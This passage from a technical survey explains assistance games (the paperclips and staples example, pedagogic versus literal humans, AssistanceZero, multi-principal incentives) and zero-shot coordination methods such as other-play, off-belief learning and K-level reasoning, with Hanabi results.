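When several agents with a shared payoff each keep receiving private observations, general methods for computing their best joint plan take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because it contains only one private fact, θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to let their imaginary coordinator plan for both agents, seeing the states and actions but not θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. If the rule is to make staples only when θ is below 0.4, and the person makes staples, the coordinator learns that θ is below 0.4.

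The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the full state. That state is the pair (*s*, θ), so the number of states is the number of world states times the number of possible objectives. Two histories that end in the same world state with the same probabilities for θ leave the coordinator with the same problem, so it can ignore the rest of the history. In technical terms, the current world state and the belief about θ are together a sufficient statistic. The assistant has seen the same history as the coordinator, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's action depends only on that state and belief.

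But the assistant can compute this belief only if it knows which rule the person was following, because Bayes' theorem requires the probability of her action under each possible θ. The coordinator knows these probabilities because it wrote the rule, whereas a real assistant has to assume them. If it assumes the wrong rule, it will choose the best plan for a wrong belief about θ.

The calculation also remains hard. With three actions and eleven possible values of θ, the coordinator must consider 177,147 (3¹¹) rules for the person in each round. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this kind of planning as still intractable for a robot that must choose its actions while helping someone.

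### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The payoff is linear in θ, so the assistant needs only the average of θ under its belief. If this average is *m*, 90 paperclips are worth 90*m*, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − *m*). The assistant should make paperclips when *m* is above 5/9, staples when it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

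Suppose the person acts as if she were alone. She makes two paperclips if θ is above one half and two staples if it is below, and has a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly one half. If an assistant that expects this behaviour sees two paperclips, it infers that θ averages 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is one half and makes 50 of each.

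But a person who knows that the assistant will respond in this way should behave differently. Her choice now determines the total output:

| Person makes | Assistant makes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Two paperclips** | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| **One of each** | 50 of each | 51 |
| **Two staples** | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each is best when 51 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own production by 0.02, but it leads the assistant to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

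So the person's best response to an assistant that learns from the demonstration is the teaching policy, not acting as if alone. Under the teaching policy, the average of θ is about 0.78 after two paperclips, 0.5 after one of each and 0.22 after two staples. The assistant should therefore keep responding as before, which makes the policy stable. The pair earns 69.27 on average, compared with 69 when the person acts as if alone.

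The gain is small here because the assistant's three options are crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task in which a person steers a robot for the first half and the robot then acts by itself. A person who steers as if alone goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A person who is teaching visits the other valuable areas too. Over 500 randomly drawn objectives, teaching led to better inferences and a smaller loss of reward. The robot learned best when it expected the person to be somewhat noisy. If it expected perfect behaviour, many objectives would produce the same path, so the robot could not tell from the path which one the person had.

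In another equilibrium, the person acts as if alone. Suppose the assistant treats one of each as a request for paperclips. A person with θ = 0.49 then gets 45.1 from making one of each and 46.92 from making two staples, so she makes staples. Acting as if alone is also best for every other θ, so she almost never makes one of each, and the assistant gets no evidence that it would be misreading that action. This pair of strategies earns 69, and neither party can raise that by changing only its own. The equilibrium disappears if the person sometimes makes one of each by accident when she is nearly indifferent, because the assistant would then learn that this action indicates a θ near one half.

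### Six codes

The person could also ask for paperclips by making staples, though making paperclips is the more natural code. Suppose the assistant responds to two staples with 90 paperclips, to two paperclips with 90 staples, and to one of each with 50 of each. Making two staples is then worth 2 + 88θ, making two paperclips is worth 90 − 88θ, and making one of each is worth 51. She should make two staples when θ is above 49/88, two paperclips when it is below 39/88, and one of each in between. The assistant's responses are best responses to that behaviour, so this reversed code is also an equilibrium.

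The person can assign the assistant's three outputs to her three actions in six ways. The same check works for each, and all six are equilibria:

| After two paperclips | After one of each | After two staples | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples | 69.27 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 50 of each | 69.03 |
| 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 69.03 |
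| 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 68.53 |
| 50 of each | 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 68.53 |
| 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 68.28 |

The worst code loses only about 1 point out of 69, because the person produces so little compared with the assistant. A mismatch loses far more. If θ is 0.9, the natural code yields 82.8 and the reversed code 81.2. If the person uses the natural code but the assistant interprets her choice by the reversed one, she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 staples, and they get 10.8. Averaged over all values of θ, this mismatch yields about 24.8. An assistant that ignored the person and always made 50 of each would do about twice as well, with 51.5.

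The natural code has a slightly higher payoff and is also easy to reach. If the assistant starts by assuming that the person acts as if alone, and the two then take turns best responding to each other, they reach the natural code in one step each. This works because the person's actions reveal her preference between paperclips and staples even before she tries to communicate it. It does not work for the red and blue buttons that a person could use to ask for tea or coffee, because someone acting as if alone has no reason to prefer either button.

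### Which kind of person to expect

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, assume that the person teaches and that the assistant expects her to. They call her behaviour pedagogic and the assistant's reading of it pragmatic, by analogy with a listener who asks why a speaker chose certain words. The person chooses imperfectly, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the team's expected payoff after that action and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. Because *Q* depends on what the assistant will infer, which in turn depends on how she chooses, Fisac and colleagues solve for her choices and its inferences together, working backwards from the end of the task.

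In a simulated kitchen used to test the method, a person wants to make soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She then waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe learns too little from this and fails to help. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

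With four recipes and β at 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time. The comparison pair, in which the person ignored what the robot was learning and the robot expected this, did so 46 per cent of the time. With a much noisier person (β at 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. In every simulation, the robot's model of the person was correct. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than one equilibrium and leave the choice among them to further research.

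*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. The paper calls a person literal if she pursues the objective directly, and a robot literal if it best responds to her. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot best responds to the pedagogic person. In one example, a robot watches a person walk and must infer whether stepping on the grass is allowed. When it is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose that grass is allowed half the time, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot then puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third, while a pedagogic robot puts it at zero, which is too low if the person is literal.

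Milli and Dragan prove that in every common-payoff game, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Write *H*₀ and *H*₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, *R*₀ and *R*₁ for the two robots, and *U* for the payoff. Then

*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁).

The first step holds because *R*₁ is the best response to *H*₁, and the last because *R*₀ is the best response to *H*₀. The middle step requires only that the pedagogic person does no worse with the literal robot than the literal person does, so the pedagogic person need not be fully rational.

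The result compares the two mistakes but not how often each would happen. In theory, a robot that is likely enough to meet pedagogic people should still assume that a person is pedagogic. In the paperclips example, this assumption makes no difference because the assistant's best response is the same to both kinds of person. The serious error there is to expect the wrong code, which the ranking does not cover.

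Milli and Dragan reused demonstrations from an experiment by Ho and colleagues to see how real people behave. Sixty online participants moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or subtracted 2 points. One group earned two cents for each point they scored themselves. The other group also earned two cents for each point a learner scored after watching them. A simulated robot then had to guess from each demonstration which colours were dangerous, out of eight possible combinations.

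The literal robot guessed better than the pedagogic one even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason seems to be that the pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90 per cent the pedagogic robot would still have guessed better than the literal one, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways the mixture did not capture.

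A more accurate model of people's behaviour does not necessarily help the robot infer their objective. When Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixed model that fitted the teaching group much better, it guessed no more accurately. They explain this with a small set of invented data in which an ambiguous action occurs twice under the second of two objectives and once under the first. One model overestimates how often the second objective leads to that action, so it predicts the data less well, but it gets the two-to-one ratio right, and inference depends on that ratio. The other model assigns the data four times the probability but makes the action equally likely under both objectives, so the robot learns nothing about the objective from seeing the action.

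These results apply to robots that infer an objective from a demonstration by someone they cannot question. They are a reason to prefer the literal assumption when the assistant knows little about the person. Fisac and colleagues' simulations show how much an assistant can gain when it knows that the person is teaching and how she does so.

### Planning against a fixed model, or committing first

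An assistant can avoid the circularity by assuming that the person follows a fixed policy and best responding to it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale than earlier work on assistance games. In its version of Minecraft, a person builds a house whose design only she can see, and an assistant adds and removes blocks alongside her. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier studies. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward and each wrong one subtracts 1.

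Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and its rewards mostly discouraged building. Their later method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the person's next moves and the rewards, and the assistant uses those predictions to search through possible plans, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does.

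They tested the assistants with a simulated person whose behaviour came from imitating human players, in 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated person alone** | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| **With the best PPO assistant** | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| **With AssistanceZero** | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

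In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. The AI assistant could learn from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

The simulated person's policy depends on the state and the goal but not on how the assistant interprets her, so only the assistant is playing a best response. This model suits building, where a correctly placed block is useful however the assistant interprets it and people have little need for a code to signal their goals. Real players can adapt to an assistant over time, which the fixed model leaves out.

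The assistant can also go first. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant commits to a policy that the person sees before she chooses her own. In their example, she has to reach a target in a maze, and the assistant decides which doors to unlock without knowing where the target is. Each choice of doors gives her a different maze, and the route she takes in each one rules out some possible targets. By varying the doors from one episode to the next, the assistant can learn what it could not learn from watching her in a single maze.

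Commitment removes the person's uncertainty about how the assistant will respond. If the paperclips assistant announced the natural code, the person's best response would be the teaching policy, and they would earn 69.27. This works only if she understands the announcement and believes it. If the assistant's policy is a large neural network, even its designers may be unable to describe it in a form she could use.

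### Learning a code through repetition

A person and an assistant who meet many times can settle on a code through experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of *T* rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before responding. Her preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed in advance. Unlike in the original assistance game, the assistant sees the reward after every round, but it does not learn what its other responses would have earned.

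Their measure of failure, assistance regret, compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight:

α × (reward of the best pair of rules) − (reward actually earned).

Their algorithms achieve an α of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63, so over a long enough series the pair earns on average at least about 63 per cent of what the best code would have earned.

No central controller directs the two algorithms during play. The person's algorithm uses her past preferences to work out which code a controller of both sides would choose, and she plays her half of it. Her algorithm is designed to change codes rarely. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action she can take. In the paperclips example, it would have three learners, each choosing among three outputs. If she keeps making paperclips to ask for paperclips, the learner for that action will find that making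 90 paperclips earns the highest reward. It would learn the reversed code just as easily. Because she rarely changes codes while the assistant adapts, the two avoid repeatedly switching at the same moment and never matching.

The regret grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/*T*^(1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two share a random string and a way of encoding the assistant's policy before they start, the regret rate improves to about √*T*, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. When the person's algorithm changes codes, she plays the agreed string of actions to alert the assistant and then spells out the assistant's new policy. With three available actions and 10,000 rounds, the string would be 17 actions long and the policy would take another three.

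Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher α in general unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With *k* signals, the assistant can give at most *k* different responses, so finding the best code includes the known hard problem of choosing *k* sets that together cover as many items as possible. In a small game, the guarantee can be of little use. In the paperclips example, 63 per cent of the best code's payoff is about 44, less than the 51.5 from ignoring the person. But that game has only 27 possible assistant policies, so a computer could check them all.

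The guarantee fails if the preferences can react to the pair's past behaviour. Suppose the person has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the reward is 1 when the assistant identifies the preference and 0 otherwise. The best code in hindsight succeeds at least two thirds of the time. But the two parties randomise independently, so an opponent who knows their algorithms can always choose a preference that the assistant will identify with probability at most one half. The pair then scores on average at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best code, however long they play.

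The method's demands on the assistant are realistic, because the assistant can use any learning algorithm that tracks a changing target well, provided it can observe the rewards. But the method also assumes that the person follows a specified algorithm, which real people do not do. This is a milder form of the coordinator's assumption that someone can program both parties. The result would apply to real users to the extent that they choose good codes and keep using them while the assistant learns.

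### Two assistants watching one person

Two assistants that watch the same person, start with the same prior and interpret her in the same way will always have identical beliefs about θ. The coordinator's calculation extends to them without adding hidden states, since θ is still the only private fact. But the coordinator would also give each assistant its own instructions, and the shared belief does not replace these.

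Suppose both assistants have become certain that the person wants office kits, each containing one paperclip and one staple. Each assistant can make 120 paperclips, 120 staples, or 50 of each. If one makes paperclips and the other makes staples, she gets 120 kits. If both make only paperclips or both make only staples, she gets none. If both make 50 of each, she gets 100, and if only one does, she gets 50. The two best plans differ only in who makes which item. If each assistant picks one item to make at random, they average 60 kits. Without a way to assign roles, they do best by both making 50 of each. This is also an equilibrium, but it produces 20 fewer kits than the best plans.

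Two copies of one deterministic program would respond in the same way to an action that both see and interpret identically, so the person cannot use such an action to assign the assistants their roles. She would have to address one of them by name, or the assistants would need to differ in some way that both could use.

Assistants from different developers may not even share a belief about the objective. In the grass example, an assistant built to expect a literal person and one built to expect a pedagogic person would draw different conclusions from seeing her take the same path. If one assistant also acts where the other can see it, its actions carry information too, and the two face the kind of difficulty that Witsenhausen's counterexample exposed.

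### Several people with different objectives

When an assistant serves several people who want different things, the players no longer share a payoff. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider an assistant that maximises some combination of people's payoffs, such as their sum. Each person cares only about her own payoff, so she may gain by misleading the assistant.

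Suppose Alice values paperclips at 0.8 and staples at 0.2, and Bob has the opposite values. The paperclips assistant asks each for a value of θ and acts on the average. If both are honest, the average is 0.5 and the assistant makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50 to each person. If Alice instead claims θ = 1, the average rises to 0.6 and the assistant makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 72 to Alice and 18 to Bob, so their total falls from 100 to 90. Bob can restore the even split by claiming θ = 0, but then the assistant learns less about what either of them values.

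Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. When people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the assistant does afterwards, only two kinds of deterministic method give every person a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do. Either the assistant has only two possible courses of action, or a single person decides.

A simulation by Fickinger and colleagues suggests that people's incentive to mislead depends on how far apart their preferences are. Two people each steered a robot through a small grid, and the robot inferred a single objective from both paths. The second person did best by steering honestly when the two had similar preferences, but did better with a misleading path when their preferences were far apart. Fickinger and colleagues also find that people have less reason to mislead when their demonstrations produce real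 rewards, because misleading then means giving up some of those rewards.

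## Agents trained separately: conventions and zero-shot coordination

A person and an assistant can settle on a shared code if they interact often enough. But agents from different developers may have to work together the first time they meet, after each has learned its habits with other partners. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, one training run controls all the agents and adjusts their policies together to raise the payoff. If the policies stop changing because no agent can gain by changing only its own, they form a Nash equilibrium. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that in two-player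 games of pure conflict like these, an optimal policy for one side does equally well against every optimal policy for the other. It therefore doesn't matter which optimal policy a training run finds.

When agents share a payoff, it matters which of the best possible profiles each one learned. Suppose two companies each train robots to pass one another in a corridor. One company's robots learn to keep left and the other's learn to keep right. Neither training run went wrong, since each team found a best possible profile, but a robot from one team will collide with a robot from the other. Each team had to settle on a side, and random differences at the start of training decided which.

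Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate runs. Let *J*(*a*, *b*) be the expected payoff when policy *a* plays the first role and policy *b* the second. If one run produces the pair (π₁, π₂) and another produces (ρ₁, ρ₂), their cross-play score is

½ [*J*(π₁, ρ₂) + *J*(ρ₁, π₂)].

The first run's self-play score is *J*(π₁, π₂). When self-play scores are much higher than cross-play scores, the agents depend on conventions that partners from other runs don't share.

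### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They receive a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A successful self-play run settles on one of the nine levers worth 1, and its agents always get 1 with each other. Two separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so the average cross-play score is about 0.11. If every agent pulled the odd lever, all pairs would get 0.9. For agents trained separately, the odd lever would be the better choice even if it paid only 0.12. But self-play that maximises the team's payoff never selects it, because agents that train together can get 1 from any other lever.

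If the levers had numbers that both designers could see, lever 1 would be a focal point and the agents could all pull it. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the designers have no shared names for the game's actions, states or observations, though they know the same game and can agree on a learning algorithm.

### Other-play

Their method, called other-play, uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, while the odd lever always stays where it is. Self-play chooses the policies that maximise *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

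the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the second agent's policy after relabelling.

Suppose both agents have the policy of pulling the third lever. After a random reshuffling, the second agent is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the policy scores one ninth. The reshuffling does not affect a policy of pulling the odd lever, which scores 0.9. Other-play therefore selects the odd lever.

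Relabelling only one agent is enough, because applying the same symmetry to both agents never changes their payoff. The other-play score therefore equals the expected payoff when each agent's policy is relabelled independently, as if two designers had no common labels. To use the method, a designer gives each agent a different random relabelling of the game in every training episode and otherwise trains them as usual. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance.

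Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours, and the players try to lay down cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a limited number of tokens to tell a partner which of its cards have a given colour or rank. The team loses a life when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends after three lost lives. The colours are interchangeable, so each of the 120 ways to permute them is a symmetry of the game.

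Agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 with their own partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training the agents on an auxiliary task, predicting whether their cards were playable, raised it to 22.07.

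Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents, averaging 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a good score with such agents did not ensure good play with people.

### Ties that symmetry does not remove

Hu and colleagues argued that if each designer chooses a learning algorithm, other-play is a best response to other-play and gives the best result that designers without common labels can achieve. Treutlein and colleagues showed that the argument assumes other-play has only one solution, or at least that all its solutions work together. They gave a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. In each round the agents get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round.

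The agents cannot tell the levers apart in the first round, so they choose at random and score 0 on average. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Both policies have an average total score of 0.5 over the two rounds, and both maximise the other-play objective. But if one agent follows "repeat after a match" and the other follows "switch after a match", every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and their average total is −0.5. If half of all training runs produce each policy, the average cross-play score is 0, the same as for agents that always choose at random.

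Relabelling the levers doesn't help, because "repeat" means the same thing whatever the levers are called. Hanabi has similar conventions. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used every colour hint to tell its partner to play its fifth card. This convention treats all colours alike, so other-play doesn't remove it. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such conventions may explain the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores for other-play without the auxiliary task.

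Other-play with tie-breaking is a proposed correction to other-play. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. In experiments, the function was a neural network with fixed random weights that turned records of play into numbers that did not depend on the labels. If the function always ranks one policy (or one set of equivalent policies) first, the method is provably both optimal for designers without common labels and an equilibrium among them. With 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores in two small games were close to the theoretical maximum.

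Treutlein and colleagues think this success shows that the problem was set up wrongly. The random weights are an arbitrary convention, and designers who can agree on them have coordinated in advance in the way that zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. A less arbitrary function might favour simpler policies, which would be a reason to repeat a successful choice rather than switch.

In some games, no reasonable tie-breaking rule would help. In a variant of the two-lever game, the first agent has an extra task at the end, so the agents are distinguishable. Under the best other-play policies, one agent switches levers after a mismatch and the other stays. If the two designers choose different agents to switch, either both agents switch or neither does, and they mismatch again. Choosing at random after a mismatch seems more sensible for strangers, but it has a lower other-play score,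 so no method that is optimal for the stated problem will learn it.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest letting designers share only high-level ideas about the algorithm, and no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related set-up in which language models write the agents' policies as short programs. The runs share only a written specification, which a critic in each run applies to each agent's program separately. The more exactly the specification prescribes the agents' behaviour, the more it resembles a convention agreed in advance.

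### Ad hoc teamwork

In ad hoc teamwork, researchers train one agent to do well when it joins a team of unfamiliar agents. In effect, the agent learns a best response to a population of possible partners. Zero-shot coordination, by contrast, assumes that the partners have also been designed to work with strangers.

The lever game shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the population consists of self-play agents spread evenly over the nine levers worth 1. The best response is to pull one of those nine, which earns an average reward of one ninth, or about 0.11. Pulling the odd lever earns nothing because no partner ever pulls it. If both designers train their agents to play with strangers, both agents pull the odd lever and get 0.9.

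Each answer is correct for the partners it assumes. If a partner pulls the odd lever with probability *q* and is otherwise one of the self-play agents, the expected reward is 0.9*q* for the odd lever and (1 − *q*)/9 for any other lever. The odd lever is better when *q* is above about 11 per cent, so a small chance of meeting an agent built for strangers is enough to justify building another one. But if nearly all agents are self-play agents, an agent that pulls the odd lever will almost always fail. An ad hoc agent that can watch its partner for a few rounds can instead find out which lever the partner prefers and pull that one.

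### Off-belief learning

Other-play needs a list of symmetries and may still leave several solutions. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to obtain a single solution by fixing what agents infer from one another's actions. Normally, what an agent should infer depends on its partner's policy, which depends on what the partner expects it to infer. Off-belief learning avoids this circle by having the agent assume, at each move, that a fixed policy π₀ produced all past actions but that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

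Let *Q*(*a* | *h*) be the expected payoff of taking action *a* after seeing history *h*, when the agent's beliefs about hidden facts come from π₀ and all later moves follow π₁. The new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a* | *h*)/*T*), where *T* is a positive number called the temperature. A lower temperature puts more probability on the best action.

Hu and colleagues prove that for any π₀ and any positive *T*, exactly one policy π₁ satisfies this definition. The proof works backwards from the last move. Beliefs at that point depend only on π₀, so each action has a fixed value, and the formula turns those values into one set of probabilities. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities, so no tie-breaking rule is needed. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier move in turn. Two designers who use the same π₀ and *T* will therefore arrive at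 the same policy, apart from training errors. The theorem requires games of limited length in which only one agent acts at a time.

The usual choice for π₀ is a random policy. A random partner's actions reveal nothing about what it knows, so the agent learns only the literal content of each signal. If its partner points out a green card in Hanabi, the agent learns that the card is green but does not conclude that it should play the card.

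A small game shows the benefit and the drawback. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a lamp or leave it off with no effect on the score, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1. Bob can decline to guess, which earns them 0.5.

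Self-play agents use the lamp as a code and get 10 with their own partners. About half of the runs use the lamp to mean "cat" and half to mean "dog", so pairs from different runs get 10 or −10 and average about 0. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as if Alice had switched it on at random, so he learns nothing from it and declines to guess. Alice's best action is therefore to remove the barrier. Without needing an agreed code, the pair then gets 5 in both self-play and cross-play, half of what such a code would earn.

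π₁ need not be an equilibrium, because the agents misjudge how their partners chose past actions. Designers can repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new starting policy. At the second level, an agent assumes that its partner's past actions were those of a sensible player sharing useful facts, and draws conclusions accordingly. Hu and colleagues prove that if the policy eventually stops changing, it is an approximate equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than *NT*/*e* by deviating, where *N* is the maximum number of moves and *e* is about 2.72. In practice, small training errors can grow from one level to the next, and in the game with the pet, runs began to differ at higher levels.

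*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses these levels to locate the conventions in a policy.

### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning also begins with a random policy. The first level is a best response to a random partner, the second is a best response to the first, and so on. Unlike off-belief learning, it assumes that the partner's future actions, as well as past ones, come from the level below.

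This makes the first level very cautious. Hu and colleagues tried a related method, in which each level responds to a mixture of all the lower ones, on the game with the pet. At the first level, Alice ended the game for a payoff of 1, because removing the barrier is pointless when Bob guesses at random. Higher levels went straight to arbitrary lamp codes and never found the solution worth 5.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that the final policy should in principle depend only on the starting policy, so designers who start from the same one should get compatible agents. But this holds only if each level has a single best response. In the lever game, an agent with a random partner earns an average of 0.1 from each of the nine equal levers and 0.09 from the odd one. Any of the nine is therefore a best response, and each higher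 level copies whichever lever the first level happened to choose. As in self-play, separate runs match one time in nine.

Off-belief learning does no better with the levers. When agents act simultaneously, its theorem doesn't apply, and in a game with one move it is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest letting the agents move in order but hiding the first choice from the second agent. The second agent then treats the first as random, so at a low temperature it divides its choices evenly among the nine equal levers. The first agent's best response is also to pull one of the nine. This makes the solution unique, but its expected reward is only 0.11, when the agents could have had 0.9. As in the climbing game, agents that start by assuming their partner acts at random can miss a much better outcome.

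How the levels are trained also matters. Early attempts at K-level reasoning in Hanabi failed. Hu and colleagues' 2020 version never scored above 7 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues compared training the levels one after another with training them all simultaneously. When the levels were trained one after another, the fifth level scored 22.77 with the fourth-level agent it had trained with but only 17.04 with fourth-level agents from other runs. It had learned the quirks of one fixed partner, and lost all its lives in about 20 per cent of games with the others. With simultaneous training, the scores were 23.47 and 23.16.

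Cui and colleagues explain that an agent whose partner keeps changing cannot rely on fine details of the partner's behaviour. The agent sees a wider range of situations and has to depend more on the literal content of hints. The researchers improved the scores further by training one more agent as a best response to all the levels together.

### Hanabi scores from 2020 to 2022

The table gives average two-player scores out of 25. The last column shows scores with an agent that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate human players in online games, or with a similar agent that Cui and colleagues used.

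| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play (2020)** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| **Other-play (2020)** | 23.93 | 15.32 | – |
| **Other-play with auxiliary task (2020)** | 24.06 | 22.07 | – |
| **Other-play, retrained for comparison (2021)** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1 (2021)** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4 (2021)** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
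| **K-level, one level at a time (2022)** | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| **K-level, all levels together (2022)** | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| **K-level with a final best response (2022)** | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

The 2020 figures come from agents with several network designs, so they are not directly comparable with the later figures. The first level of off-belief learning shows that Hanabi agents can score within about three points of the best teams without any conventions. By the fourth level, almost all of that gap has disappeared.

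Every method scores much lower with the agent that imitates human play than in cross-play. Cross-play scores between runs of one algorithm can be inflated because the runs share habits. Other-play agents consistently learned to indicate playable cards by rank. The retrained agents averaged 22.81 with another agent of the same kind, but 4.05 with an agent trained to use colour hints. Nothing in the rules of Hanabi makes rank the right choice, so part of their cross-play score reflects a bias in the training method that other partners might not share.

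### When the agents know different versions of the game

All these methods assume that the game itself is common knowledge. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*. Each agent sees its own inaccurate copy of the game, but the distribution of possible games and how the errors arise are still common knowledge. In their version of the lever game, three levers have random payoffs averaging 5, each agent sees the payoffs with its own errors, and the agents lose 2 if they pick different levers.

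They show how to turn this into an ordinary zero-shot coordination problem. The true game becomes part of the hidden state, and each agent's copy of the game becomes one of its private observations. Game theorists do the same when they treat private information about an objective as an agent's type. Existing methods such as other-play then apply to the larger game.

Self-play agents again did well with their own partners and generally badly with others. Agents trained with other-play on the larger game did well when their partner's copy was about as accurate as their own. When one agent had a more accurate copy, the pair did only as well as if both had the less accurate one. Anwar and colleagues then trained agents with many different levels of error. In a 16-round version, where each agent sees the other's last choice, a pair with one perfect copy and one very poor copy did about as well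 as a pair with two perfect copies. The extra training made little difference when the game had only one round, since the agents had no chance to learn from each other.

Both agents need this training. When only one agent was trained this way, the pair did not do much better. Performance also fell as the number of agents rose from two to five. The method still relies on common knowledge about the kinds of errors to expect. However, agents coordinated well in one test where each had only a rough idea of how accurate its partner's copy was.

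### Results from 2025 and 2026

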